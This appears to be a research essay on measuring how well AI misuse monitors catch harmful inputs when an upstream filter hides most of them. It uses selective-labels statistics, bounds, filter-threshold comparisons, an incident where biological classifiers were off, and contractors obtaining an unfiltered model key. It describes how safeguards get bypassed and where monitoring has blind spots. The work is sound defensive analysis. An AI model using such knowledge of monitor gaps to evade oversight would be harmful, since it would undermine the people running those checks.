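An AI company faces this problem if its staff read most of the conversations a monitor flags but few of the others. The method can also fill in a monitor's missing verdicts on blocked inputs. This assumes that, among harmful inputs with the same recorded features, the monitor would flag the blocked ones at the same rate as the ones the filter let through. In the running example, the filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful inputs. Suppose reviewers sort those 1,000 inputs by wording.

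| Harmful inputs | Blocked | Passed | Passed and flagged | Weight | Estimated flags, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 888 | 25 | 24 | 36.5 | 876 |
| Disguised | 12 | 75 | 16 | 1.16 | 19 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 40 | | 895 |

Only 25 of the 913 blunt inputs passed, so each of those 25 counts 36.5 times. This raises the estimated recall from 40% to 89.5%. The estimate equals the monitor's true stand-alone recall because, in this example, wording accounts for the whole difference between blocked and passed inputs.

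Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on a few cases. If the monitor had flagged 23 of the 25 blunt inputs instead of 24, the estimate would have been 85.9%. The effect is much larger in an example from Cronin and Vickers, where finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also cite a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

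They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% of the results. The test's true ranking score was 0.750, where guessing would score 0.5. The corrected scores were right on average, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, about as imprecise as scores from a study of 100 people with full verification. Standard confidence intervals did not reflect this imprecision and contained the true score only 77% of the time. The correction is much steadier when more misses are known. In a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases, changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the corrected sensitivity by only about three points.

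### Filters that let nothing similar through

Reweighting needs *overlap*, meaning every kind of case must have had some chance of being let through. Most filters violate this condition by design. A filter with a fixed threshold scores each input and blocks everything above, say, 0.8, so an input's *pass probability*, its chance of being let through, is one below the threshold and zero above it. Weighting by these probabilities gives every passed input a weight of one and produces the original 40% again. The blocked inputs contribute nothing to the estimate, because no input with a similar score passed.

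In the table above, the filter passed some blunt inputs and blocked others, but this overlap exists only because the table leaves out the filter's score. The 25 blunt inputs that passed scored lower than the 888 that the filter blocked, and something about them must have lowered their scores. Perhaps they were in a language that the filter handles poorly. If the monitor handles it poorly too, the correction will understate the monitor's recall on the blocked inputs. The analyst must therefore either use the score and lose the overlap, or leave it out and rely on an assumption that is harder to believe.

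De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. People tend to agree on the clearest cases, so the outcomes of those cases never appear. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can still make predictions about murder defendants, but only by extrapolating from people charged with other crimes.

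De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts where they agree. If the chance of observing an outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, the analyst records the experts' prediction as the outcome, then reweights the remaining cases. They tried this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 47,305 children. The method made little difference with the real outcomes, because call workers had confidently screened out few of the reports. In a second test with partly artificial outcomes, the researchers set the workers' confident rejections to be correct. A model trained only on investigated reports then did badly on the rejected ones, and testing it on investigated reports alone did not reveal the failure.

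This remedy suits AI filters less well. Call workers were predicting the outcome the researchers wanted to know, but a filter classifies whether an input is harmful, not whether the monitor would have flagged it. Developers also deliberately set some filters to block many harmless requests, so a confident block is weak evidence even of harm.

### Signals that the log does not keep

Reweighting can also fail when the filter used information that was not logged. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives interviews, documents and "unlogged history" as examples of such information. An AI filter might use a user's past behaviour or the model's internal activations. If the log keeps only the text and the verdict, two inputs may look identical to the analyst even though the filter had very different information about each.

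Schubert and colleagues, whose heart-attack models did worse than chance on untested patients, examined whether weighting could fix this kind of failure. They simulated a disease with two forms, only one of which was visible on an electrocardiogram. The invisible form made up 70% of cases. Doctors could also see a warning sign that did not appear on the electrocardiogram, present in 90% of patients with the invisible form and 10% of the others. The doctors tested 90% of patients who had the sign. The researchers then trained models on tested patients and scored them on untested ones.

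| Training method | Score on untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the electrocardiogram alone | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the true chance of testing | 0.638 |
| Trained only on the visible form, no weighting | 0.638 |

Weighting by the recorded information changed nothing. Weighting by the true chance of testing worked, but calculating that chance required a warning sign that doctors saw and that was missing from the model's inputs. An analyst would not have that information in practice.

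The last row suggests another approach, which the researchers also tried on real patients. They trained separate models for different heart conditions on electrocardiograms from 13,589 people in Chongqing who had all had an invasive examination of their arteries. They then tested the models on 65,854 emergency visits at another hospital by patients who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. A model for blocked coronary arteries, which usually leave signs on an electrocardiogram, scored 0.709 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days. A model for unstable angina, which can leave the trace normal, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of visits that the angina model rated most dangerous, 5.7% were followed by such an event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth it rated safest. Cardiac events are only a proxy for missed disease, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that the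 angina model ranked patients in reverse.

A text monitor could go wrong in the same way. Suppose reviewers open an innocent-looking conversation only when something outside it, such as a victim's complaint, points to the user. The innocent-looking conversations they label will then be harmful more often than innocent-looking conversations in general, and a monitor trained on those labels may learn to flag bland text. A developer could reduce this risk by training the monitor only on harms that are visible in the text it receives, and using other checks for the rest. Reviewers would then need to record whether they found harm and, if so, how they recognised it.

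### Bounds that need no assumption

Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, took a different approach. If an outcome can only lie within a known range, the observed data limit its average, however somebody selected the cases. A monitor either flags an input or does not, so its recall on blocked harmful inputs, *b*, must lie between 0 and 1. With *f* for the share of harmful inputs that the filter blocks and *a* for the monitor's recall on those that pass, this gives:

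(1 − *f*) × *a* ≤ stand-alone recall ≤ (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f*

In the running example, where *f* is 90% and *a* is 40%, the formula gives the range of 4% to 94%. Sampling error adds little to this range. If the 40% came from only 100 harmful inputs, its margin of error would be about ten points either way, but this would move each end of the range by only one point. An operator could conclude only that, without the filter, the monitor would miss between 60 and 960 of the 1,000 harmful inputs.

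Logs are much more informative about a monitor when the filter before it is weak. If the filter blocked only 10% of harmful inputs, the range would be ten percentage points wide, and the operator might not need anything beyond the logs.

Even the range of 4% to 94% depends on someone having read enough blocked inputs to estimate that 900 were harmful. Without that estimate, anywhere from none to all of the 9,900 blocked inputs could be harmful, and stand-alone recall could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%. Known totals can help much more in other settings. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with cancer. National statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2%, which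 implies a rate of about 1% among those without a mammogram. The national rate determines the average for the untested women because the unknown quantity is the cancer rate itself. For a monitor behind a filter, the unknown quantity is how many of the blocked harmful inputs it would catch, which can't be worked out from the total number of harmful inputs.

An analyst can also assume only that the monitor does at least as well on blocked harmful inputs as on passed ones, which puts its stand-alone recall between 40% and 94%. This assumption is plausible when layers tend to miss the same kinds of inputs, but it would be wrong for a monitor that no longer catches blunt requests because its training data contained none. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, similarly combined test results with assumptions about infection among untested people. They reported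 ranges and concluded that infection might be substantially more common than official counts indicated.

Sometimes only one end of the range is useful. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studies the reports that the National Basketball Association publishes on the last two minutes of close games. League reviewers assess every foul that referees call, but they assess uncalled plays only when they consider them important. In 223 games from the 2015–16 season, they listed 591 correct calls and 170 missed fouls. Referees therefore called at most 591 of 761 fouls, or 78%, since any missed foul that the reviewers left out would lower the figure. If the reports listed only 60% of missed fouls, the rate would be 68%. The lower bound is 2.4%, which assumes that every uncalled contact was a foul. *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski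 and Barnhart, 2003) had already presented a general version for medicine, which finds the region containing every pair of sensitivity and specificity values that fits the data.

An AI company that reads every flagged conversation, but learns of misses only through complaints and incidents, can calculate the same kind of ceiling. In the running example, the monitor catches 40 of the harmful inputs that pass the filter and misses 60. If the company knew about only 20 of those misses, it could conclude that the monitor catches at most 40 out of 60, or 67%. The true figure is 40%, so the ceiling is valid but would be badly wrong as an estimate.

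### Limiting how different blocked inputs can be

Analysts often know too little to assume that blocked and passed cases are alike, but enough to rule out the most extreme differences. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst state a limit on the difference. For cases with recorded features *x*, they define:

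δ(*x*) = P(outcome | not selected, *x*) − P(outcome | selected, *x*)

Setting δ to zero gives the assumption behind reweighting, and leaving it unrestricted gives Manski's bounds. Intermediate values give a range that widens as the analyst allows larger differences.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses odds to set limits on hidden outcomes in general, and the same approach is convenient for recall. The limit keeps the odds that the monitor flags a blocked harmful input between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for a similar one that passed. For the running example, this gives the following ranges for stand-alone recall.

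| Limit Γ | Without using wording | Using wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 40% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 27% to 55% | 86% to 91% |
| 5 | 15% to 73% | 78% to 93% |
| 10 | 10% to 82% | 67% to 93% |
| No limit | 4% to 94% | 4% to 94% |

An analyst who did not record wording and chose Γ = 10 as a generous limit would report a range that excludes the true value of 89.5%. Without wording, Γ would have to be at least 28.5, because the odds of a flag are 19 to 1 on blocked harmful inputs and 2 to 3 on passed ones. Recording one relevant feature helps far more here than choosing a cautious limit on Γ. These ranges leave out sampling error, which is large in the last column because it relies on 25 blunt inputs that passed.

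Γ has to come from outside the log, for example from laboratory tests. In Karne's test on indirectly worded requests, the odds that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a request were about 1.4 times as high when the model refused it as when the model answered it. For the attention probe, they were almost 9 times as high. An operator with a monitor like the attention probe would therefore have reason to set Γ to at least 10, even after accounting for wording. This is only a rough guide, because a filter may select quite different inputs from those a model refuses.

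Analysts can also ask how large the difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the example with wording recorded, stand-alone recall stays above 80% until Γ reaches about 4. Rambachan and colleagues report a breakdown value of this kind for a credit score, using 372,346 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had default outcomes only for the roughly one-third of applications that ended in a loan. The score's average squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. To rule out this disparity, someone would have to argue that applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans. The score's overall ability to rank applicants was more sensitive to such differences. It was 0.637 if similar applicants with and without loans were equally likely to default, but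 anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 if those without loans could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default.

Instead of guessing a limit, an operator can derive one from a related measurement that exists for every case. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of using credit card defaults to learn about mortgage defaults, assuming that the two outcomes agree equally often for people with and without a mortgage. An AI operator could use a monitor that reads only inputs as a stand-in for one that reads outputs. Suppose the input monitor, run over the stored text, flags 90% of blocked harmful inputs and agrees with the output monitor on 92% of the harmful inputs that passed the filter. If the two monitors would agree equally often on blocked harmful inputs, the output monitor would flag between 82% and 98% of them, and its stand-alone recall would be between 78% and 92%. The agreement rate might differ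 on blocked inputs, but the operator can at least explain where the range came from.

Expert judgement is a weaker substitute. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because life support was ended or another terminal event occurred. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Prediction models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the others, so known outcomes alone were a poor basis for choosing between models. The paper treats the experts' estimates as beliefs, not outcomes, and the same caution would apply to specialists' guesses about how a model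 would have answered a blocked request.

All of these limits come from comparing blocked cases with similar cases that passed, which is why Rambachan and colleagues assume overlap. If a fixed threshold blocks every similar case, the analyst has no rate among passed cases to compare with and has to extrapolate or return to the worst-case bounds.

### Rare and severe harm

Average recall can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose ten of the 1,000 harmful inputs ask for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the filter blocks all ten. The monitor's recall on these ten could be anything from 0% to 100%. Missing all of them would lower its overall stand-alone recall by only one percentage point, so even a narrow range for the average would leave its recall on these ten almost entirely unknown.

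Mansouri derives bounds on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The paper gives an example of how little we can learn about this measure from selected data. Suppose an analyst sees outcomes for a quarter of a population, half of them yes and half no. One model always predicts no and another always predicts yes, so both are wrong on half of the observed cases. If every hidden outcome is no, the first model is wrong on 25% of the worst half of its cases and the second on 100%. If every hidden outcome is yes, the figures swap, but the observed records stay the same.

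More data of the same kind narrows the reported range but cannot reduce it to a single value. In simulations with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases shrank the range's average width from 0.614 to 0.147. Even with unlimited data, the width would be 0.095.

Mansouri then compared three models for predicting loan defaults, using 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Only 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. A model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest loss in the worst 5% of cases among issued loans. But it had the highest such loss across all applicants, assuming no hidden difference between the two groups, at 0.813 compared with 0.733 for the best model. The estimates for all applicants rely heavily on extrapolation, because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the company's minimum and none of them received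 a loan.

A more convincing test used loans with known outcomes. Mansouri hid about 55% of them in 20 different ways, each time making the hidden loans differ from the visible ones by up to Γ = 3. An analyst who assumed no difference would have ranked the models in all 120 comparisons, 16 of them wrongly. At the 5% tail, using the correct limit on this difference settled 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left 23 open. Mansouri knew the limit, but an operator would not.

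The losses in these experiments are errors in predicted probabilities, so applying the method to AI monitors would require a loss that reflects how dangerous each missed input is. The paper's method for choosing which hidden outcomes to uncover could still be useful. It starts with the cases where the unknown outcome would change the tail loss most, relative to the cost of finding out. In the loan data, uncovering about 16% of hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed loss cutoff, while uncovering the same number at random removed 16%. An AI operator might therefore start with blocked inputs where the monitor's verdict is hard to predict and a miss would be very dangerous. But inputs chosen this way do not represent the rest, so the operator would still need a limit such as Γ for those left unexamined. A random sample narrows the bounds more slowly, but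 it allows a direct estimate for all blocked inputs without assuming how they differ from passed ones.

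## Comparing lenient and strict filters, and periods without one

Some filters pass requests that others would block, just as some judges release defendants whom others would jail. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the lenient judges' records show what happens when the kind of defendant that strict judges jail is released. An analyst can then use these outcomes instead of assuming that stopped cases resemble the ones that went ahead. Economists call this a natural experiment because nobody planned the variation as a study.

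### Bail judges in New York City

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then asked whether it would make better release decisions than the judges. They focused on missed court dates because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

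Some of the evidence came directly from the records. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. But a different release rule would also free some people whom the judges had jailed, so evaluating such a rule runs into the selective labels problem again.

To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges. Court schedules largely determined which judge heard a case, so judges who sat in the same borough, in the same month and on the same weekday should have seen similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released about 83% of defendants. The researchers started with those released defendants and asked which of them a stricter judge should jail.

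If stricter judges had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have prevented the same number of missed court dates while jailing only 48.2% as many extra defendants. If they had jailed the same number of extra defendants in that order, the reduction in missed court dates could have been 75.8% larger. So the stricter judges also jailed many low-risk defendants, rather than just the next-riskiest people.

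The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. The algorithm could cut crime (here mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar predicted risk, which relies on the same assumption as reweighting. The comparison between judges is more convincing because it uses outcomes that the courts observed.

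In the working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues report similar results in a national dataset and find that judges treated "noise" as if it were signal. This inconsistency is bad for defendants but useful to researchers, because judges sometimes release nearly every kind of defendant. A software filter with a fixed threshold always gives the same input the same verdict, so to find similar variation in an AI system, an analyst needs filters with different settings, or times when the settings changed.

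### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by several of the same researchers, turned the comparison between judges into a general procedure called *contraction*. It estimates how often a new decision rule would fail at a chosen release rate:

1. Take all the cases that the most lenient decider handled.
2. Rank the cases that this decider released by the new rule's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share still released falls to the target rate.
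4. Count the failures among those that remain, and divide by all the cases the decider handled.

If the lenient decider handled *N* cases and released *R* of them, reaching a target release rate *r* means removing *R* − *rN* of the released cases. Suppose the most lenient judge hears ten cases and releases eight. To match a stricter colleague's release rate of 60%, contraction removes two of the eight.

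| Case | Predicted risk | Lenient judge | Outcome | After contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Jailed | Unknown | Jailed |
| 2 | 75% | Released | Missed court | Removed |
| 3 | 60% | Released | Missed court | Removed |
| 4 | 45% | Released | Returned | Released |
| 5 | 40% | Released | Missed court | Released |
| 6 | 35% | Jailed | Unknown | Jailed |
| 7 | 30% | Released | Returned | Released |
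| 8 | 20% | Released | Returned | Released |
| 9 | 15% | Released | Returned | Released |
| 10 | 5% | Released | Returned | Released |

One of the six remaining defendants missed court, which gives a failure rate of one in ten. If two in ten of the stricter judge's defendants are released and then miss court, the algorithm does better at the same release rate. (With only ten cases this could easily be luck. A real comparison needs a lenient decider with a long record.)

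Contraction can work even when the data omit information that judges used. A strict judge might jail someone because of how they behaved in the courtroom, which no dataset records. The lenient judge sees a similar mix of people and releases many like those the strict judge jailed, so the count includes their outcomes. Reweighting the strict judge's releases can't recover those outcomes.

This works only if the lenient judge's cases are comparable to other judges' cases. If court clerks send minor charges to the lenient judge, that judge's defendants will fail less often regardless of the release rule. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the release decision. A lenient judge who also arranges reminders about court dates would make release look safer than it would be under another judge.

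A subtler problem is that contraction measures the algorithm as a second screen behind the lenient judge, rather than as the only decision-maker. An algorithm deciding alone would jail its four highest risks, cases 1 to 4 in the table, and release case 6. The lenient judge jailed case 6, so nobody knows whether that defendant would have returned, and the algorithm's true failure count could be one or two. The difference is small if the lenient judge jails few people, or mostly people the algorithm would also jail. In an AI stack, the developer may plan to build exactly this arrangement, with a second screen behind a lenient filter.

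Contraction cannot test a rule more lenient than the most lenient decider. To estimate failures at a 90% release rate, an analyst would have to release case 1 or case 6, and neither has an outcome. Contraction also doesn't help with the clear-cut cases that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, where all the experts agree. AI companies probably have the same problem with explicit requests for help with biological weapons, because a developer would want every version of its filter to block them.

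### Two thresholds and one monitor

Suppose a company uses two filters in front of the same monitor. The strict one is the filter from the running example, which blocks 900 of every 1,000 harmful inputs. The lenient one scores inputs the same way but has a higher blocking threshold, so it blocks only 600. If the two filters receive similar traffic, the company can subtract one set of results from the other to learn about some of the inputs that the strict filter blocks.

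| Per 1,000 harmful inputs | Strict filter | Lenient filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the monitor | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 40 | 310 | 270 |
| Monitor's recall | 40% | 77.5% | 90% |

The last column covers the 300 harmful inputs that only the lenient filter lets through. The monitor catches 270 of them, a much higher share than it catches of the inputs the strict filter misses. The log still contains no monitor verdicts on the 600 harmful inputs that both filters block, so the worst-case range for stand-alone recall narrows only from 4%–94% to 31%–91%.

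The subtraction assumes that the lenient filter passes everything the strict one passes. This always holds if both filters use the same score and the lenient one has a higher threshold, but it may not hold if they use different classifiers. If the lenient filter blocks some attacks that the strict one passes, the subtraction offsets those attacks against the ones that only the lenient filter passes, and the 90% no longer describes any particular group of inputs.

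Unlike people who study judges, AI developers can run the strict filter over traffic that has already passed the lenient one. This identifies each extra input directly, so no subtraction is needed. It also tests whether the two groups of users are alike. If they are, the monitor's recall on harmful inputs in the lenient filter's traffic that the strict filter would also have passed should be about 40%, as it is in the strict filter's log. If it were 20%, the two groups must be sending different kinds of requests, and developers should not apply results from one group to the other. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the users could still differ in the requests that the strict filter blocks.

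### Extrapolating to a filter that blocks nothing

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull developed a way to estimate risk among all defendants, including those whom even the most lenient judge would detain. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), they examined whether differences in risk explained why New York judges released white and Black defendants at different rates. To do this, they needed the average risk of all defendants in each group, including those in jail.

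Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compared each judge's release rate with the share of released defendants who later missed court or were arrested again. More lenient judges tend to release riskier people, so this misconduct rate usually rises with the release rate. Extending the trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of the misconduct rate for an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which would be the average for all defendants. The researchers concluded that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently.

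For a monitor, the corresponding estimate is its stand-alone recall, meaning its recall behind a filter that lets everything through. This estimate can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. With the two filters above, the monitor's recall is 40% when a tenth of harmful inputs pass and 77.5% when four-tenths pass. A straight line through these points reaches an impossible 152.5% when everything passes. If the analyst instead assumes that the monitor would catch 90% of the harmful inputs that the lenient filter blocks, the estimate is 85%. The true figure in this example is 89.5%, so the second assumption comes fairly close, but the analyst couldn't tell from the two filters' data that it is better than other plausible assumptions.

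Data from more filters would show more of the trend, but how far it must be extrapolated matters most. If a lenient filter passed 95% of harmful inputs, even the worst choice of curve could change the estimate by only five percentage points. Some judges release almost every defendant, but a company is unlikely to run a filter that lenient on purpose, though it may do so by accident.

### Where strictness varies in AI systems

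AI companies often give different users different safeguards, but seldom at random. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) records an October 2024 plan to adjust safeguards for some partners after assessing their trustworthiness and whether their work was beneficial. Anthropic also has outside organisations testing pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

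Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be an ideal pair to compare if they had the same users. They share the same weights, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary written for security professionals, notes, but they differ in both filter coverage and who gets access. A vetted security team using Mythos 5 may send many requests that resemble attacks, but few of those requests come from criminals. Anthropic could use them to measure how a monitor performs on that team's work, but would learn little about the people whom Fable 5's filters block.

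Differences in filtering between countries are more promising if they arise for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as when a local data centre received an update. But language, law and common uses also vary between countries. Attackers can also choose which product to use, whereas defendants can't choose their judge. Someone blocked by one product can open an account with another, and people who trade jailbreaks soon learn which is easier to get past. The lenient product then attracts more attackers, probably more skilled ones, so the monitor behind it looks worse than it would if users had been assigned at random.

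Comparing traffic before and after a filter change avoids some of these problems, because many of the same people use the product in both periods. If a company raises its blocking threshold at noon on a Tuesday, that morning's traffic is a reasonable comparison for that afternoon's. By the following month, users will have adapted, and the monitor or the model may have changed as well. The comparison is also poor if the company changed the threshold because of what users were doing. Anthropic planned in 2024 to update its classifiers with data from monitoring, its bug bounty and its responses to incidents. Under such a policy, a wave of attacks in July leads to a stricter filter in August, and July's traffic reflects both the more lenient filter and an unusual number of attacks.

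A company that tightens its filter already has some evidence about what its monitor misses. It can run the new filter over requests from the previous weeks, select the harmful ones it would now block, and check how the monitor handled them at the time. Under a 30-day retention rule like Anthropic's, it has to do this within a month of the change. Loosening a filter produces new evidence about inputs the old threshold would have blocked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026, so companies do loosen filters even for severe risks.

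The value of a staged launch as evidence depends on who gets the new filter first. If a company starts with accounts whose identifiers end in a certain digit, the groups are effectively random, and the launch is close to a deliberate experiment. If the company starts with volunteers or large corporate customers, the early group may contain hardly any attackers.

An outage can be the best natural experiment, because the filter may block nothing, leaving no need to extrapolate. The filter must fail open, letting requests through, and the later layers and logs must keep working. The cause must also be unrelated to the traffic. A broken configuration file meets this condition, but a filter overwhelmed by automated attacks does not, because it fails when its inputs are least typical. A short outage that nobody notices shows how monitors handle the usual inputs, while a long or well-known one also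 attracts people who would not have tried while the filter was working.

### Anthropic's eleven months without biological classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an accidental outage of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, but Anthropic said many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable threat actors it worries about.

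A software flag meant for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". As a natural experiment, the gap therefore lacks the most valuable records: later monitors' verdicts on requests that the classifiers would normally have blocked. But the raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic searched them afterwards.

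It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web gives these results:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Others | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

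Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that short conversations are so reassuring. He argues that someone building a weapon might be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve.

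If thousands of contractors had been openly asking for help with biological weapons, the scan would almost certainly have flagged far more than 62 conversations outside known teams and exercises. Smaller numbers of contractors are much harder to rule out. Dividing 62 by 133 million does not give a rate of misuse, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and the 62 conversations were only suspicious.

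How much the scan can rule out depends on its recall. If it had the same independent chance *r* of flagging each of *n* conversations in which someone sought help with a weapon, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a recall of 50%, finding none would rule out five or more such conversations with 95% confidence. At 10%, it would rule out only 29 or more, and at 4%, which was Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests in Karne's test, only 74 or more. Sonnet 5 is a far stronger model, so its recall is probably much higher. But the formula assumes that misses are independent, and the scan might miss every conversation from one person who used the same disguise throughout.

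The scan could have missed some attacks because it read only what people wrote, and some attacks become visible only in the model's answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different Anthropic monitor, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count any misuse that both missed. Since June 2026, the same monitor has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is a reason not to trust any single scan too much. In a separate investigation of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, later found that it had overlooked a relevant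 set that included one further incident, and then widened the search to about 481 million.

The red-teaming transcripts are a weak point too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that one of its vendors could probably have hired a threat actor before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the access they needed. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if those 30 were a random sample and all were clean, about 34 of the 378 could still be problem conversations. Reading the rest might not reveal a malicious contractor, because their requests could be identical to those of an honest contractor doing the same job.

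The transcripts would be more useful for testing monitors than for counting misuse. Anthropic could run its blocking classifiers over them to identify what the classifiers would have stopped, check whether the model refused, and then run its output monitors on the answers. For harmful requests from contractors, this would measure the monitors' recall on inputs that the filter normally blocks, which can't be calculated from ordinary logs. The red-teaming transcripts would supply most of the harmful cases. If Anthropic has separate records of which exercises involved biology, it could also count how many of those the scan failed to flag.

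Those results would still apply to contractors, who differ from customers in that they work under their own names and write many of their prompts as assigned tasks. Most of them probably didn't know the classifiers were off, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do if they knew. In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. These users had sought out access, so the incident is no better a guide to ordinary customers than the longer gap is.

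The gap does reveal something that no comparison of thresholds could, which is that harmful inputs can go around a filter as well as through it. Anthropic wrote that its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. If a share *g* of harmful inputs bypasses every layer, and the layers miss a share *m* of the rest, then:

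system miss rate = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*

In the running example, where *m* is 6%, a bypass rate of 1% raises the system miss rate to 6.9%. For a stack that misses only 0.1% of what it receives, the same bypass rate raises the system miss rate to 1.1%, eleven times the rate that a perfect test of the layers would measure.

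## Letting a random share of blocked inputs through

An operator can get evidence about blocked inputs by deliberately letting a small, random share of them through, a design called *random pass-through*. It doesn't have to wait for a natural experiment, such as a filter breaking or a threshold changing. Because the operator sets the odds, it knows exactly how likely each input was to get through, which it rarely knows in a natural experiment.

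The design adds one random draw to an ordinary filter:

1. The filter scores the input and reaches its usual verdict.
2. If the verdict is to pass, the input goes on as normal, with a pass probability of 1.
3. If the verdict is to block, software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the pass probability, say 0.1, the input goes on anyway. Otherwise the filter blocks it.
4. The log stores the score, the original verdict, the pass probability and what happened to the input.

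A released input goes to the next layer, which can still stop it. The model may refuse the request, or a monitor may cut off the answer. The test is valid only if the later layers treat released inputs like any others. For instance, if the monitor can see a tag on released inputs, it may flag them because of the tag.

The log needs to include both the original verdict and the pass probability. Without them, an analyst couldn't tell a released input from any other passed input, and would count it once instead of ten times when the pass probability is one in ten.

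### Stripe's released charges

The payments company Stripe uses this design to measure card fraud. Its fraud system, Radar, gives each charge a risk score and blocks the riskiest. Stripe learns that a charge was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, but nobody disputes a charge that never went through. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains Stripe's solution with made-up figures for a million charges. In the example, Stripe allows every charge that scores below 50 and a random 5% of those that score above it.

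| Score | Charges | Allowed | Fraud among those allowed | Each counts as | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
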